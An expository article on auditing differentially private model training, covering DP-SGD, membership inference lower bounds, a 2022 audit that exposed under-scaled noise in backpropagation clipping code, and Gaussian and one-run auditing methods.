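# Florian Tramèr and coauthors on auditing differentially private training

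## What does private training promise, and how can an audit test it?

Differential privacy (DP) provably limits how much the result of a computation on personal data can depend on any one record. In machine learning, that computation is training a model. Without protection, someone who holds a trained model can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in the training data, and in the worst case can extract the record itself. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed DP, but that a lack of standards still makes vendors' claims about it hard to judge.

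A privacy proof covers an algorithm on paper, but the code that handles the data may not implement that algorithm correctly. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) inspected the internals of 12 open-source DP libraries and found 13 privacy violations. A privacy audit usually works from outside the software. The auditor attacks the training procedure and measures how much it leaks.

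Florian Tramèr, who leads a research group on security and machine learning at ETH Zurich, wrote two papers on such audits with colleagues at Google and DeepMind. Andreas Terzis, Thomas Steinke, Matthew Jagielski and Nicholas Carlini worked on both, and Milad Nasr was first author of the second. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) showed that a published training method did not meet its claimed privacy guarantee because its code added too little noise. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of training runs needed for an audit from thousands to two.

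### The guarantee

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that D′ holds one extra example. Such datasets are neighbours. Training involves chance (random starting weights, random batches, added noise), so each dataset leads to a probability distribution over possible models. DP requires the two distributions to be close. Name any outcome, say "the finished model is very confident about this photograph": its probability under one dataset may exceed its probability under the other by at most a fixed factor, plus a small allowance for failure. Written out for a training algorithm M, the requirement is that for all neighbouring datasets and every set S of outcomes

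Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same with D and D′ exchanged.

The strength of the guarantee depends mostly on the factor e^ε, which is about 1.1 when epsilon is 0.1, about 2.7 when epsilon is 1, and close to 3,000 when epsilon is 8. A smaller epsilon therefore means stronger privacy. Delta should be smaller than one over the number of training examples, because an algorithm that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with epsilon at zero and delta at about one over that number.

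Some papers define neighbours by replacing an example instead of adding one. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the same epsilon gives a guarantee roughly twice as strong under that convention. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* and found that several key auditing papers never state which convention they use.

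### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, a vector that describes how the model's error (its loss) changes with each parameter. It then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process thousands of times. DP-SGD is the private version. Others had proposed it earlier, but *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) made it practical for neural networks. One step of DP-SGD works as follows.

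1. Draw a random batch, in which each example of the dataset has the same small probability q of taking part.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a limit C, scale it down to length C, and otherwise leave it alone.
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise to every coordinate, with standard deviation σC, where σ sets the strength of the noise.
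5. Divide by the expected batch size and move the parameters against the resulting noisy average.

Noise can hide an example only if it is scaled to the sensitivity, which is the most that one example can change the computed quantity. Clipping limits each example's gradient to length C, so one extra example changes the sum of gradients by at most C, and the sensitivity is C. Without clipping, a single very large gradient could stand out above any fixed amount of noise. A programmer who underestimates the sensitivity will add too little noise. Nothing in the training run will look wrong, and the model will probably be more accurate than it should be.

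Each training step leaks a little information, and these leaks add up, which is called composition. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) states the basic rule that k steps with a guarantee of (ε, δ) each have a joint guarantee of (kε, kδ). Random batches reduce the privacy loss from each step roughly in proportion to q, because most steps don't use a given example and an attacker doesn't know which ones do.

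Summing the epsilons of all the steps gives totals above 10,000 for accurate neural networks, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. Abadi and colleagues devised a tighter way to calculate the total. For 10,000 steps with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their method gives an epsilon of about 1.26, while the best general theorem of the time gave 9.34. The lower figure comes from a better proof about the same training run, with the same noise and the same final model. A published epsilon is therefore the best bound proved so far, and the real leakage might be much smaller.

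### Why the guarantee binds every attack

A membership inference attack is used to guess whether a given example was in the training data. Models tend to have a lower loss on examples they have trained on, so a simple attack computes the model's loss on the example and answers "member" if it falls below some threshold. To measure such an attack, an auditor trains many models on D′, which contains the example, and many on D, which lacks it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of "member" answers for models trained on D′, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share for models trained on D.

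Now let S be the set of all models for which the attack answers "member". The probability that training on D′ produces a model in S is the true positive rate, and the probability that training on D does so is the false positive rate. Put these into the definition of DP and rearrange:

(TPR − δ) / FPR ≤ e^ε.

This bound holds for any attack, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows every other example in the dataset. Every attack sorts models into those it judges were trained with the example and those it judges were not, and the definition limits every possible way of sorting them. With an epsilon of 1, an attack that wrongly says the example was used in 1% of cases where it wasn't can correctly say so in at most about 2.7% of cases where it was.

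Kairouz and colleagues also proved the converse. An algorithm satisfies DP exactly when every attack, on every pair of neighbouring datasets, obeys both this inequality and its mirror image, (1 − FPR − δ) / FNR ≤ e^ε, where FNR is the share of members that the attack misses. DP is therefore equivalent to a limit on membership inference. This limit also protects against extraction, because an attacker who cannot tell whether a record was in the dataset cannot extract it.

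### Running the inequality backwards

Solving the inequality for ε gives ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR). A proof gives an upper bound on ε, and an attack with known success rates gives a lower bound. When the two bounds nearly meet, the audit is tight, and a better proof or attack would improve them little. If the lower bound exceeds the claimed upper bound, the proof may be wrong, the code may depart from the proof, or the audit may be flawed, for instance because the auditor tuned the threshold on the same models used in the final count.

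A failed attack does not confirm a DP guarantee, because the guarantee covers all pairs of neighbouring datasets and all attacks, while an audit tries one pair and one attack. Tramèr and colleagues write that if their chosen test image had failed to expose a violation, the guarantee would have been no better confirmed than before. Annamalai and colleagues, however, write that when an auditor fails, programmers and clients "can be assured" of the guarantee at some level of confidence. This seems too strong, because the confidence level accounts for chance in the training runs but not for the auditor's choice of an uninformative example or a weak attack.

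Cryptography is a better comparison, and Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea make it in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020). Years of failed attacks on a cipher are a reason to trust it, and they inform its design, but they can't replace analysis. Jagielski and his coauthors call measuring privacy by experiment alone hopeless, because nobody can anticipate all future attacks.

### Why raw rates will not do

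An auditor doesn't know an attack's true rates and has only counts from a finite number of models, which can be badly misleading. Suppose an attack on 1,000 models of each kind answers "member" only once, correctly. The observed true positive rate is 0.001 and the observed false positive rate is zero, so dividing the first by the second would seem to show that epsilon is infinite. Tramèr and colleagues warn that two more trials, one producing a false positive and the other a miss, would reduce the lower bound to zero.

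Auditors usually correct for this with the Clopper-Pearson interval, a 1934 method that turns an observed count into a range of plausible true rates. They then use the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate. For the single lucky hit, these are about 0.00003 and 0.0037 at 95% confidence. Their ratio is far below 1, so the audit does not certify any leakage.

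Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a chosen example and 1,000 without it, and the attack outputs "member" for 300 of the first group and 100 of the second. The raw ratio is 3, which suggests an epsilon of ln 3, or about 1.1. The 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals put the true positive rate at 0.272 or more and the false positive rate at 0.120 or less. (If the true positive rate were below 0.272, 300 or more hits would turn up less than 2.5% of the time.) The ratio of those two bounds is about 2.3, which gives a lower bound on epsilon of ln 2.3, or about 0.8; a delta of 10⁻⁵ makes no visible difference. This audit would refute a claimed epsilon of 0.5 but not a claimed epsilon of 1, even though the raw estimate is above 1.

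The number of runs also limits how large an epsilon an audit can certify. With 1,000 models of each kind, even an attack that never errs shows only that epsilon is at least 5.60, at 95% confidence. An audit of this size therefore could not refute a claimed epsilon of 8, even if the claim were badly wrong.

### The audits of 2020 and 2021

Annamalai and colleagues trace DP auditing back to 2013. Early tools ran simple algorithms millions of times, which is impractical when each run trains a neural network. Jagielski and colleagues brought auditing to DP-SGD in 2020, to measure how far the proofs overstate the leak rather than to find bugs. They used data poisoning, planting a few examples designed to leave a recognisable mark on the model and then testing for the mark. Ordinary poisoned examples rely on large gradients, which clipping shrinks. Theirs instead pushed the model in the direction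 along which the natural data vary least, where even a small push remains visible. On a small network trained on shopping records with a proved epsilon of 4, this attack gave a lower bound of 0.46 on epsilon, against 0.04 for standard membership inference. Across their experiments, the lower bounds came within a factor of roughly ten of the proved upper bounds. Better proofs had already reduced the upper bounds more than a thousandfold, and Jagielski and colleagues concluded from the remaining gap that no further improvement on that scale was possible.

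Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, asked which of the attacker's powers account for the remaining gap. The proof for DP-SGD assumes a powerful attacker, with abilities including seeing every intermediate model and controlling gradients, so they tested six attackers with progressively more of these powers. The weakest saw only the finished model's outputs and used an ordinary image as the test example. Against models with a proved epsilon of 4, trained on a standard set of small photographs, this attack certified a lower bound of 0.31. Its raw rates, 1.7% true positives and 0.2% false positives, would have suggested about 2.1, so the low figure reflects the small number of hits as well as the weakness of the attack. Stronger attackers planted a malicious example, watched all the intermediate models, changed the planted example during training, or inserted a gradient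 of their own.

Only the sixth attacker's result, an epsilon of 3.6, came close to the proved limit of 4. This attacker chose the entire dataset so that the other examples produced no gradients to obscure the planted one, and set the learning rate to zero so that the model never changed. No one would train a model that way, but the DP guarantee holds for every dataset and every setting. The result therefore means that nobody can prove a much smaller epsilon for DP-SGD without assuming a weaker attacker. It remained unknown whether training on an ordinary dataset can leak as much as the proof allows. The amount of computation also remained a problem. The experiments with the weakest attacker alone took 3,000 hours of GPU time, even though the models were small for the time.

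## How did an audit refute a published privacy claim?

The 2020 and 2021 audits measured how loose the proven privacy bound for DP-SGD was. In 2022, Tramèr and colleagues used the same technique to check whether the code for a new algorithm provided as much privacy as its inventors claimed.

In February 2022, Stevens, Ngong and colleagues reported in *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* that the algorithm, backpropagation clipping, reached 98.7% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with an epsilon of 0.07. The best earlier version of DP-SGD had reached 98.1% with an epsilon of 2.93. At an epsilon of 2.93, an attack's true positive rate can be up to about 19 times its false positive rate, while at 0.07 it can be only about 7% higher. The new method therefore appeared to offer near-perfect privacy and better accuracy.

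### Clipping inside the network

In a neural network's forward pass, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and passes the result on. The backward pass computes an error signal for each layer, from last to first. This signal is the change in the loss per unit change in that layer's output. In a fully connected layer, where every input connects to every output, one example's gradient for the weights is the outer product of the input and the error signal, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The length of this gradient is the length of the input times the length of the error signal.

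DP-SGD clips each example's gradient, which in a linear layer is the product of the layer's input and the backward signal. Backpropagation clipping instead clips those two factors separately, the input to length C₁ and the backward signal to length C₂. One example can then change the layer's gradient by at most C₁ · C₂, and the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to each layer's gradient in proportion to that layer's bound. Convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image, need a different measure of length for the signal, but the scheme is otherwise the same.

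The method is also easy to implement. Ordinary deep learning software computes one gradient for the whole batch, so DP-SGD needs extra code to get a gradient for each example. The inputs and backward signals are already available for each example, so Stevens and colleagues could clip them with a few lines of code.

They reported these results, with delta at 10⁻⁵ throughout. FashionMNIST consists of small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 of small colour photographs.

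| Dataset | Best earlier DP-SGD | Backpropagation clipping, as claimed | Same clipping, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1% at ε = 2.93 | 98.7% at ε = 0.07 | 98.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 86.1% at ε = 2.7 | 88.6% at ε = 0.87 | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.2% at ε = 7.53 | 74.0% at ε = 3.64 | 74.4% |

Stevens and colleagues attributed the improvement to aggressive clipping. Their best MNIST settings were C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0.01, which gives a sensitivity of 0.01, roughly a hundredth of the usual clipping limit, and a smaller sensitivity requires less noise. But clipping can't fully explain the improvement, because once the limit is low enough to clip most examples, lowering it further shrinks the gradients as much as the noise. In hindsight, the last column of the table was a warning sign, because the noise that supposedly provided such strong privacy lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage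 point on every dataset.

### The audit

Tramèr and colleagues chose the settings that had given the most accurate MNIST model, which were 25 epochs (passes through the data) and batches of 4,096. With the official code, these settings gave an accuracy of 98.9% and a claimed epsilon of 0.21. They treated the training code as a black box that takes in a dataset and returns a model. D was the MNIST training set of 60,000 images, and D′ was the same set with one poisoned example added.

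The poisoned example was an image from the MNIST test set with a wrong label. A model that has not trained on such an image will give the wrong label a low probability, and so have a high loss on it. Training on the image may lower that loss somewhat. To find a suitable image, the auditors ran the attack on each of the first 25 test images, training 1,000 models with each one and another 1,000 on plain MNIST. They kept the image that gave the highest lower bound on epsilon and added a checkerboard pattern in one corner, hoping to make it more distinctive. They say this recipe has no theoretical justification.

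To choose a threshold for the loss, they then trained 2,000 more models, half with the poisoned example and half without, and tried every possible value. The ratio of true to false positives was highest at 2.64. With this loss function, a loss below 2.64 means the model gives the wrong label a probability above about 7%.

They then discarded all these models and trained new ones for the final count, 100,000 on D and 100,000 on D′. The image chosen from 25 and the threshold chosen from many will have scored best partly by luck, and reusing the same models in the final count would have made that luck look like leakage.

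The attack answered "member" for 4,922 of the models trained with the poisoned example and for 174 of those trained without it. If epsilon really were 0.21, a false positive rate of 174 in 100,000 would allow at most about 216 true positives. Clopper-Pearson intervals at an extreme level of confidence put the true positive rate above 4,491 in 100,000 and the false positive rate below 274 in 100,000, which gives

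ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ ln 16.4 ≈ 2.79.

If the code met its claim, the probability of such a result would be below 10⁻¹⁰. The audit's lower bound is more than ten times the claimed upper bound.

Tramèr and colleagues write that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, and that they trained the rest to certify a larger epsilon and to get a nicer-looking figure. At two models a minute, training 1,000 models takes about 8 hours on one V100 graphics processor. The time may be shorter, since they report training over 250,000 models in 50 hours on eight of these processors, or about ten models a minute per processor. The estimate leaves out the 28,000 models used to choose the image and the threshold. An auditor starting from scratch would also have to search for these, though perhaps with far fewer models.

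The weakest attack in the 2021 experiments also saw only the finished model, and it certified very little leakage. This one worked because the code leaked so much. It also worked on a standard dataset, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the scheme fails in real situations as well as in contrived worst cases. That conclusion is fair for the 60,000 ordinary images. But the extra example was a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard in the corner, which the auditors had picked as the most exposed of 25, so the experiment does not measure how much a normal digit leaks.

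### The error in the code

A black-box audit can show that code leaks without showing why. Tramèr and colleagues found the cause by reading the code, which did the following for each batch B of |B| examples.

1. It computed the loss of the batch as an average, L(B) = (1/|B|) · Σ L(x), summing over the examples x in the batch.
2. It ran the backward pass from this average. Each example's error signal therefore entered the network already multiplied by 1/|B|.
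3. It clipped this shrunken signal to length C₂, and the layer's input to length C₁. One example's share of the batch gradient could therefore be as long as C₁ · C₂.
4. It set the sensitivity to C₁ · C₂ / |B| and scaled the noise to that.

The code averaged the gradients before clipping, so the clipping limit applied to the average and the sensitivity was C₁ · C₂. The last step, dividing by the batch size |B|, therefore made the noise 4,096 times too small. That step would have been correct if the code had clipped first, because each example's gradient would then have length at most C₁ · C₂ and averaging would divide its influence by |B|.

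Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, audited what appears to be the same mistake, and they write it compactly. If gᵢ is the gradient of example i and clip cuts a vector to length C, DP-SGD computes

(1/|B|) · Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise,

and the faulty version computes

Σ clip(gᵢ / |B|) + noise,

with noise of the size that suits the first formula. The two sums are equal as long as no gradient is long enough to be clipped, so training can look entirely normal. With a limit of 0.01 and batches of 4,096, an example's original signal had to be longer than about 41 before the clipping changed it at all. Xiang and colleagues watched the noisy gradients during training and detected the violation from a single run, at every privacy level they tried.

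They attribute the fault to "incorrect analysis", but the evidence suggests that the error was in the code. Stevens and colleagues' paper gives the sensitivity for the MNIST settings as 0.01, which is C₁ · C₂ with no division by the batch size. Tramèr and colleagues also call the fault an implementation error. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and, according to Tramèr and colleagues, were fixing the code by increasing the noise to match the theory.

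A much cheaper test would also have caught the mistake. The gradient g of a batch is a sum of |B| contributions, one from each example. If the sensitivity is s, no contribution is longer than s, so by the triangle inequality the total cannot be longer than |B| · s:

‖g‖ ≤ |B| · s.

A programmer can check this in a single training run, before the noise is added. With the code's value for s, the right-hand side is 0.01 for the audited settings, and Tramèr and colleagues found that the gradients exceeded this limit. With s = C₁ · C₂, the limit is about 41 and the code passes. A violation proves that the sensitivity is wrong, but the check could easily miss a sensitivity that is only slightly too small, because contributions that point in different directions partly cancel.

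Tramèr and colleagues say the accuracy drops "significantly" once the noise matches the true sensitivity, but they give no figure. A rough calculation suggests why it drops. At the audited privacy level, the correct noise has a standard deviation of about 2.2 for each weight, while the entire gradient of the network's last layer, with hundreds of weights, can't be longer than about 1.4. The faulty code added noise of about 0.0005 per weight, which explains why its 98.9% accuracy equalled the accuracy that Stevens and colleagues reported without noise.

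Others had made the same kind of mistake before. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar cases. One was in the code of a research project called VIPS, whose authors found and fixed it before peer-reviewed publication. The other was in TensorFlow Privacy, an open-source library for private training. Tramèr reported that issue in 2020, and it was still unresolved in 2022. *DP-MAC* (2019), a paper on another private training method, corrects a similar mistake from its own earlier version in an appendix. A faulty gradient computation had cut the effective noise by up to 99% during training, so the first version reported wrong test results.

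### How much did the code really leak?

The audit's figure of 2.79 is only a lower bound on the faulty code's epsilon, and the true value could be higher. It therefore doesn't show that the faulty code is more private than the best earlier version of DP-SGD, which had an epsilon of 2.93. The formulas in Stevens and colleagues' paper can be used to calculate the guarantee that the faulty code could still support, though neither paper does so.

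Stevens and colleagues track the privacy loss with a quantity called rho. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation s protects a quantity with sensitivity Δ, the loss is ρ = Δ² / (2s²). The rhos of successive steps add up, and the total converts to an epsilon by

ε = ρ + 2 · √(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

In the audited setting, each layer has a rho of 10⁻⁵ at each step. Each example is in one batch per epoch, so over 25 epochs and four trainable layers the total rho is 100 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.001. With a delta of 10⁻⁵, the formula gives an epsilon of about 0.216, close to the claimed 0.21.

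Rho is inversely proportional to the square of the noise, so making the noise 4,096 times smaller raises the total rho by a factor of 4,096², or about 16.8 million, to nearly 16,800. The formula then gives an epsilon of about 17,700, which allows one probability to be e^17,700 times another and therefore guarantees no meaningful privacy.

The figure of 17,700 is an upper bound, and the true epsilon may be well below it. The calculation assumes that an example can use the full clipping limit in every layer. This can't happen in the last layer, because the error signal from this loss function is never longer than √2 before the division by |B|, and clipping starts only at 41. Repeating the calculation for the last layer alone, with this smaller sensitivity, still gives an epsilon of about 20. The earlier layers have no fixed limit like this, because their signals also depend on the weights of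 the layers after them. The best guarantee that this accounting supports is therefore somewhere between very weak and worthless. The audit certified a lower bound of 2.79 on epsilon.

Part of the shortfall is statistical. With 100,000 models of each kind and the same extreme confidence level, even an attack that made no mistakes could have certified an epsilon of only about 8.3. The rest comes from the attack, which missed 95% of the models trained with the poisoned example. The audit was still strong enough to refute the claimed epsilon of 0.21, but the same code with the same bug would have passed if the claim had been 3.

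### The advice

Tramèr and colleagues recommend running strong audits routinely, even for algorithms that come with a proof. The sensitivity check takes far less computation, but a programmer would only think to run it if they already suspected the sensitivity. An audit can be run without any theory about where the mistake is, and it would detect a leak caused by a wrong proof, a misplaced division or a broken random number generator, provided the leak was large enough.

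Software that verifies privacy proofs automatically doesn't depend on finding an effective attack, as audits do. Annamalai and colleagues explain that it hasn't replaced audits because programmers must write the algorithm in a special language, the tools don't verify the basic noise-adding routines, and they struggle with anything as complex as DP-SGD. Cebere and colleagues propose adding tests for privacy bugs to the automated pipelines that check software before its release.

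The other recommendations concern publication. Tramèr and colleagues praise Stevens and colleagues for releasing code that reproduced every aspect of their paper, and say the analysis would have been much harder without it. They also ask authors to write their algorithms as close to the intended code as possible, showing individual examples wherever the algorithm handles them one at a time. Stevens and colleagues did this for standard DP-SGD, writing a loop over the examples in a batch. Their description of backpropagation clipping has no such loop, which makes it harder for readers and programmers to see whether the clipping comes before or after the averaging.

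## How can two training runs replace thousands?

The 2022 audit needed many finished models because it relied on no assumptions about the training code. Such an audit can certify a large epsilon only by showing that false positives are very rare. Even an attack that never makes a mistake would need about 11,000 models of each kind to certify an epsilon of 8 at 95% confidence. Training that many digit classifiers is affordable, but training some large models even once costs millions of dollars.

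In their 2023 paper, Nasr and colleagues reduced the number of training runs needed by using the auditor's knowledge that DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise. Someone who knows that heights follow a normal distribution can measure a few hundred people and estimate how many in the population are taller than 2.10 metres, even if nobody measured is that tall. Similarly, an auditor who knows the shape of the noise can measure common outcomes and calculate the probability of rare ones.

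### From error rates to a curve

An attacker can always lower the false positive rate (FPR) by answering "member" less often, but then misses more members. The trade-off function gives the lowest false negative rate (FNR) that any attack can reach at each FPR. A guarantee of (ε, δ) puts a floor under this curve, made of straight lines:

FNR ≥ max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · FPR, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR)}.

Two algorithms with the same epsilon and delta can have quite different curves above that floor. The curve for Gaussian noise bends and touches the floor only where one of the two error rates is tiny.

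Gaussian DP uses the bent curve itself as the guarantee. Take two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means a distance μ apart. An algorithm satisfies Gaussian DP with parameter μ if detecting one example is at least as hard as telling which of these distributions a single number came from. In symbols,

FNR ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Solving for μ turns an attack's error rates into an estimate of the leak:

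μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR).

Putting the upper Clopper-Pearson limits of both error rates into this formula gives a lower bound on μ. Each μ then corresponds to an epsilon for any chosen delta, through

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

Nasr and colleagues consider an algorithm that adds Gaussian noise to a result, with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. Suppose an attack, measured over unlimited trials, has an FPR of 0.23 and an FNR of about 0.69. This is close to the best possible attack at that FPR, but the old formula gives an epsilon of only ln(0.31/0.23), or 0.3, so an auditor might conclude that the proof overstates the leak threefold. The Gaussian formula gives a μ of about 0.24, which converts to an epsilon of about 0.9.

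The old formula would reach 1 only with a threshold so strict that about 6 in 100,000 non-members passed it, and measuring such small rates takes very many trials. When Nasr and colleagues repeated the 2021 worst-case audit, the old formula needed 100 million observations to give a tight bound, while the Gaussian formula needed 1,000.

### A trial at every step

The other saving comes from counting each training step as a trial. DP-SGD's proof holds even if the attacker sees every noisy gradient, and a white-box audit uses this access. At each step, the auditor does the following.

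1. Draw two random batches of ordinary data, clip and sum the gradients in each, and add fresh Gaussian noise to both sums.
2. Add a canary gradient to the second sum. The canary is zero in every coordinate except one, where it equals the clipping limit C.
3. Take the dot product of the canary with each noisy sum, and record both results.
4. Update the model and go on to the next step.

The dot product with this canary gives one coordinate, up to a constant. A network has so many parameters that the ordinary gradients contribute almost nothing to any one of them, so the first record is nearly pure noise and the second is noise plus the canary. If the auditor rescales the records so that the canary counts as 1, they come from normal distributions with means 0 and 1 and the same standard deviation σ. Telling these distributions apart is the problem that defines Gaussian DP, with μ = 1/σ.

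A run of 2,500 steps therefore yields 2,500 records of each kind. Each step adds new noise, so each record is close to an independent trial, as each finished model was in the earlier audits. Nasr and colleagues write that they train two models, one with the canary and one without. Their pseudocode updates only one model but processes two batches per step. Either way, the audit takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

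Suppose σ is 2, so that μ is 0.5, and the auditor sets the threshold halfway between the two means. The attack then errs about 40% of the time in each direction, which is only slightly better than guessing. With 2,500 trials of each kind, the upper limits on these error rates are about 42%, so the auditor can certify a μ of at least 0.40, most of the true 0.5, without observing any rare events.

The choice of threshold also matters much less. For a threshold z, the FPR is 1 − Φ(z/σ) and the FNR is Φ((z − 1)/σ). The formula for μ then gives z/σ − (z − 1)/σ = 1/σ, which doesn't depend on z. The old formula has a single best threshold, far out in the tail. In one test with 5,000 observations, that threshold gave a lower bound of zero, and the old formula would have needed roughly 250 million observations to match the Gaussian one.

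The auditor must still extend the bound from one step to the whole run. Under Gaussian DP, k steps that each have parameter μ have a joint parameter of μ√k. With random batches, each example is included in a step only with probability q, so the curve for that step is no longer exactly Gaussian. Nasr and colleagues therefore convert the single-step bound into a noise level and compose the steps numerically. The final epsilon is the one a tight proof would give for the largest amount of noise consistent with the observations.

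### How close the bounds came

The 2021 audit had certified a lower bound of less than 1 on CIFAR-10, where the proved epsilon was 8, even with canary gradients and access to every update. Nasr and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of image network, to 79% accuracy at the same proved epsilon. The table gives their lower bounds from the old and new formulas, each calculated with Clopper-Pearson intervals and with a Bayesian method that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues proposed in 2022.

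| Proved ε | Old formula, Clopper-Pearson | Old formula, Bayesian | Trade-off curve, Clopper-Pearson | Trade-off curve, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 2.65 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.07 | 5.80 | 7.09 |

The training data made little difference to the audit. At a proved epsilon of 8, the trade-off curve with Clopper-Pearson intervals gave an audited epsilon of 6.40 for a network trained on shopping records and 7.14 for a Wide ResNet trained on random pixels with random labels. So ordinary training data does little to hide a canary gradient from an attacker who sees every update.

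Few real attackers can insert their own gradient, so Nasr and colleagues also tried canary images. They adjusted each image until its gradient was nearly perpendicular to the average gradient of similar data, so that the gradient would stand out in the sum. On the Wide ResNet, the bounds were still nearly tight for proved epsilons below 10, but they were much looser on a simpler convolutional network.

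### What the figures assume

The assumption that an attacker sees every update is realistic in federated learning, where many devices exchange updates to train a shared model. An attacker who has only the finished model doesn't see these updates.

The assumption of a Gaussian shape is more fragile. Randomised response, for example, reports a secret bit truthfully 57% of the time and flips it otherwise. Its epsilon is 0.3, and an attack on it can have an FPR of 0.23 and an FNR of 0.69, as in the example above. The old formula correctly gives 0.3, while the Gaussian formula gives 0.9, three times the true value. An auditor who used the Gaussian formula could wrongly conclude that this algorithm violates a claimed epsilon of 0.5.

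For DP-SGD the risk is smaller, because the claim specifies Gaussian noise of a certain size, which fixes the whole curve. Error rates reliably below that curve refute the claim, whatever the code is doing. But faulty code may not add Gaussian noise at all, so the size of the reported epsilon is least trustworthy when there is a bug. With 1,000 models of each kind, Nasr and colleagues' formula can give an epsilon as high as 44 with Bayesian intervals. That figure comes from extending two bell curves far into their tails, because 2,000 trials are too few to observe a ratio of e^44 between two probabilities.

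The audit also calculates the leak over the whole run from the leak per update, rather than observing it. This is reasonable for canary gradients, which have the full permitted length at every step, but more doubtful for canary images. Nasr and colleagues measured the images' leak per step over only the first 250 steps, because later steps leaked less, and they appear to have composed that figure over all 2,500. If so, the bound overstates what the canary images leaked. The method would also probably miss an error in how the code draws its batches, because in most of the experiments the canary was present at every audited step.

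Nasr and colleagues also used the same observations to choose the threshold that gave the highest bound and to make the final count. They acknowledge that this is "technically not valid", but note that it is common practice and argue that with Gaussian DP any threshold gives about the same answer. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, point out that this holds for exact error rates but not for observed ones, which fluctuate. They simulated 10,000 audits of a Gaussian mechanism with a known μ in each of 12 settings. At 95% confidence, at most 5% of the lower bounds should exceed the true μ, but in the worst setting 19.4% did.

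Dorseuil and colleagues also re-ran the white-box audit on CIFAR-10, using a convolutional network, and compared the original procedure with valid ones. The valid procedures gave much looser bounds. The average bound fell from 6.83 to 5.38 at a proved epsilon of 8, from 3.11 to 1.84 at 4, and from 0.54 to 0.04 at 1. Part of the drop is overcorrection, because in the simulations the valid methods' bounds exceeded the true epsilon in fewer than 0.5% of audits, when 5% would have been allowed. If any threshold does give about the same result, the simplest remedy is to fix one before looking at the data.

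The Bayesian column of the table also needs caution, because a Bayesian credible interval doesn't limit how often the procedure errs in repeated use, as a Clopper-Pearson bound does. It states what someone who started from a particular prior should believe. Nasr and colleagues say that comparing the two may be slightly unfair, and that it is unclear whether the numerical approximation behind the Bayesian figures yields a sound lower bound. The 5.80 is therefore the more cautious of their two figures for epsilon 8, although it also depends on the choice of threshold.

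### Many canaries in one run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, reduced the number of training runs to one without assuming any particular kind of noise. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training once, the auditor scores each canary, for example by its loss, then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in and the lowest-scoring ones were out, and abstains on the rest.

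All the guesses concern the same model, so they are not independent trials, but the coin flips are independent. If delta is zero, even someone who saw the model and knew every other coin flip could guess the remaining one correctly with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is about 73% when epsilon is 1. Steinke and colleagues proved that a high number of correct guesses is therefore no more likely than if each guess were a separate toss of a coin with that bias. A small correction is needed when delta is not zero. If 800 of 1,000 guesses are correct, for example, epsilon is at least about 1.25 at 95% confidence.

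The method also works when the auditor sees only the finished model, but its bounds are looser. With access to every update, it gave a lower bound of 1.8 on epsilon for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where the proved upper bound was 4. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

Some of this looseness is unavoidable, as Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, proved for the case where delta is zero. They give examples of algorithms with no privacy guarantee at all that a one-run audit can hardly distinguish from private ones:

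- An algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record exposes that person completely, but tells the auditor nothing about the other canaries.
- An algorithm that publishes the whole dataset with a small probability p, and otherwise nothing, will usually look harmless in a single run. The best possible share of correct guesses is 1/2 + p/2.
- An algorithm that publishes only whether the sum of many secret bits is odd or even reveals any one bit to someone who knows all the others. The one-run auditor doesn't know the others, and can only guess at random.

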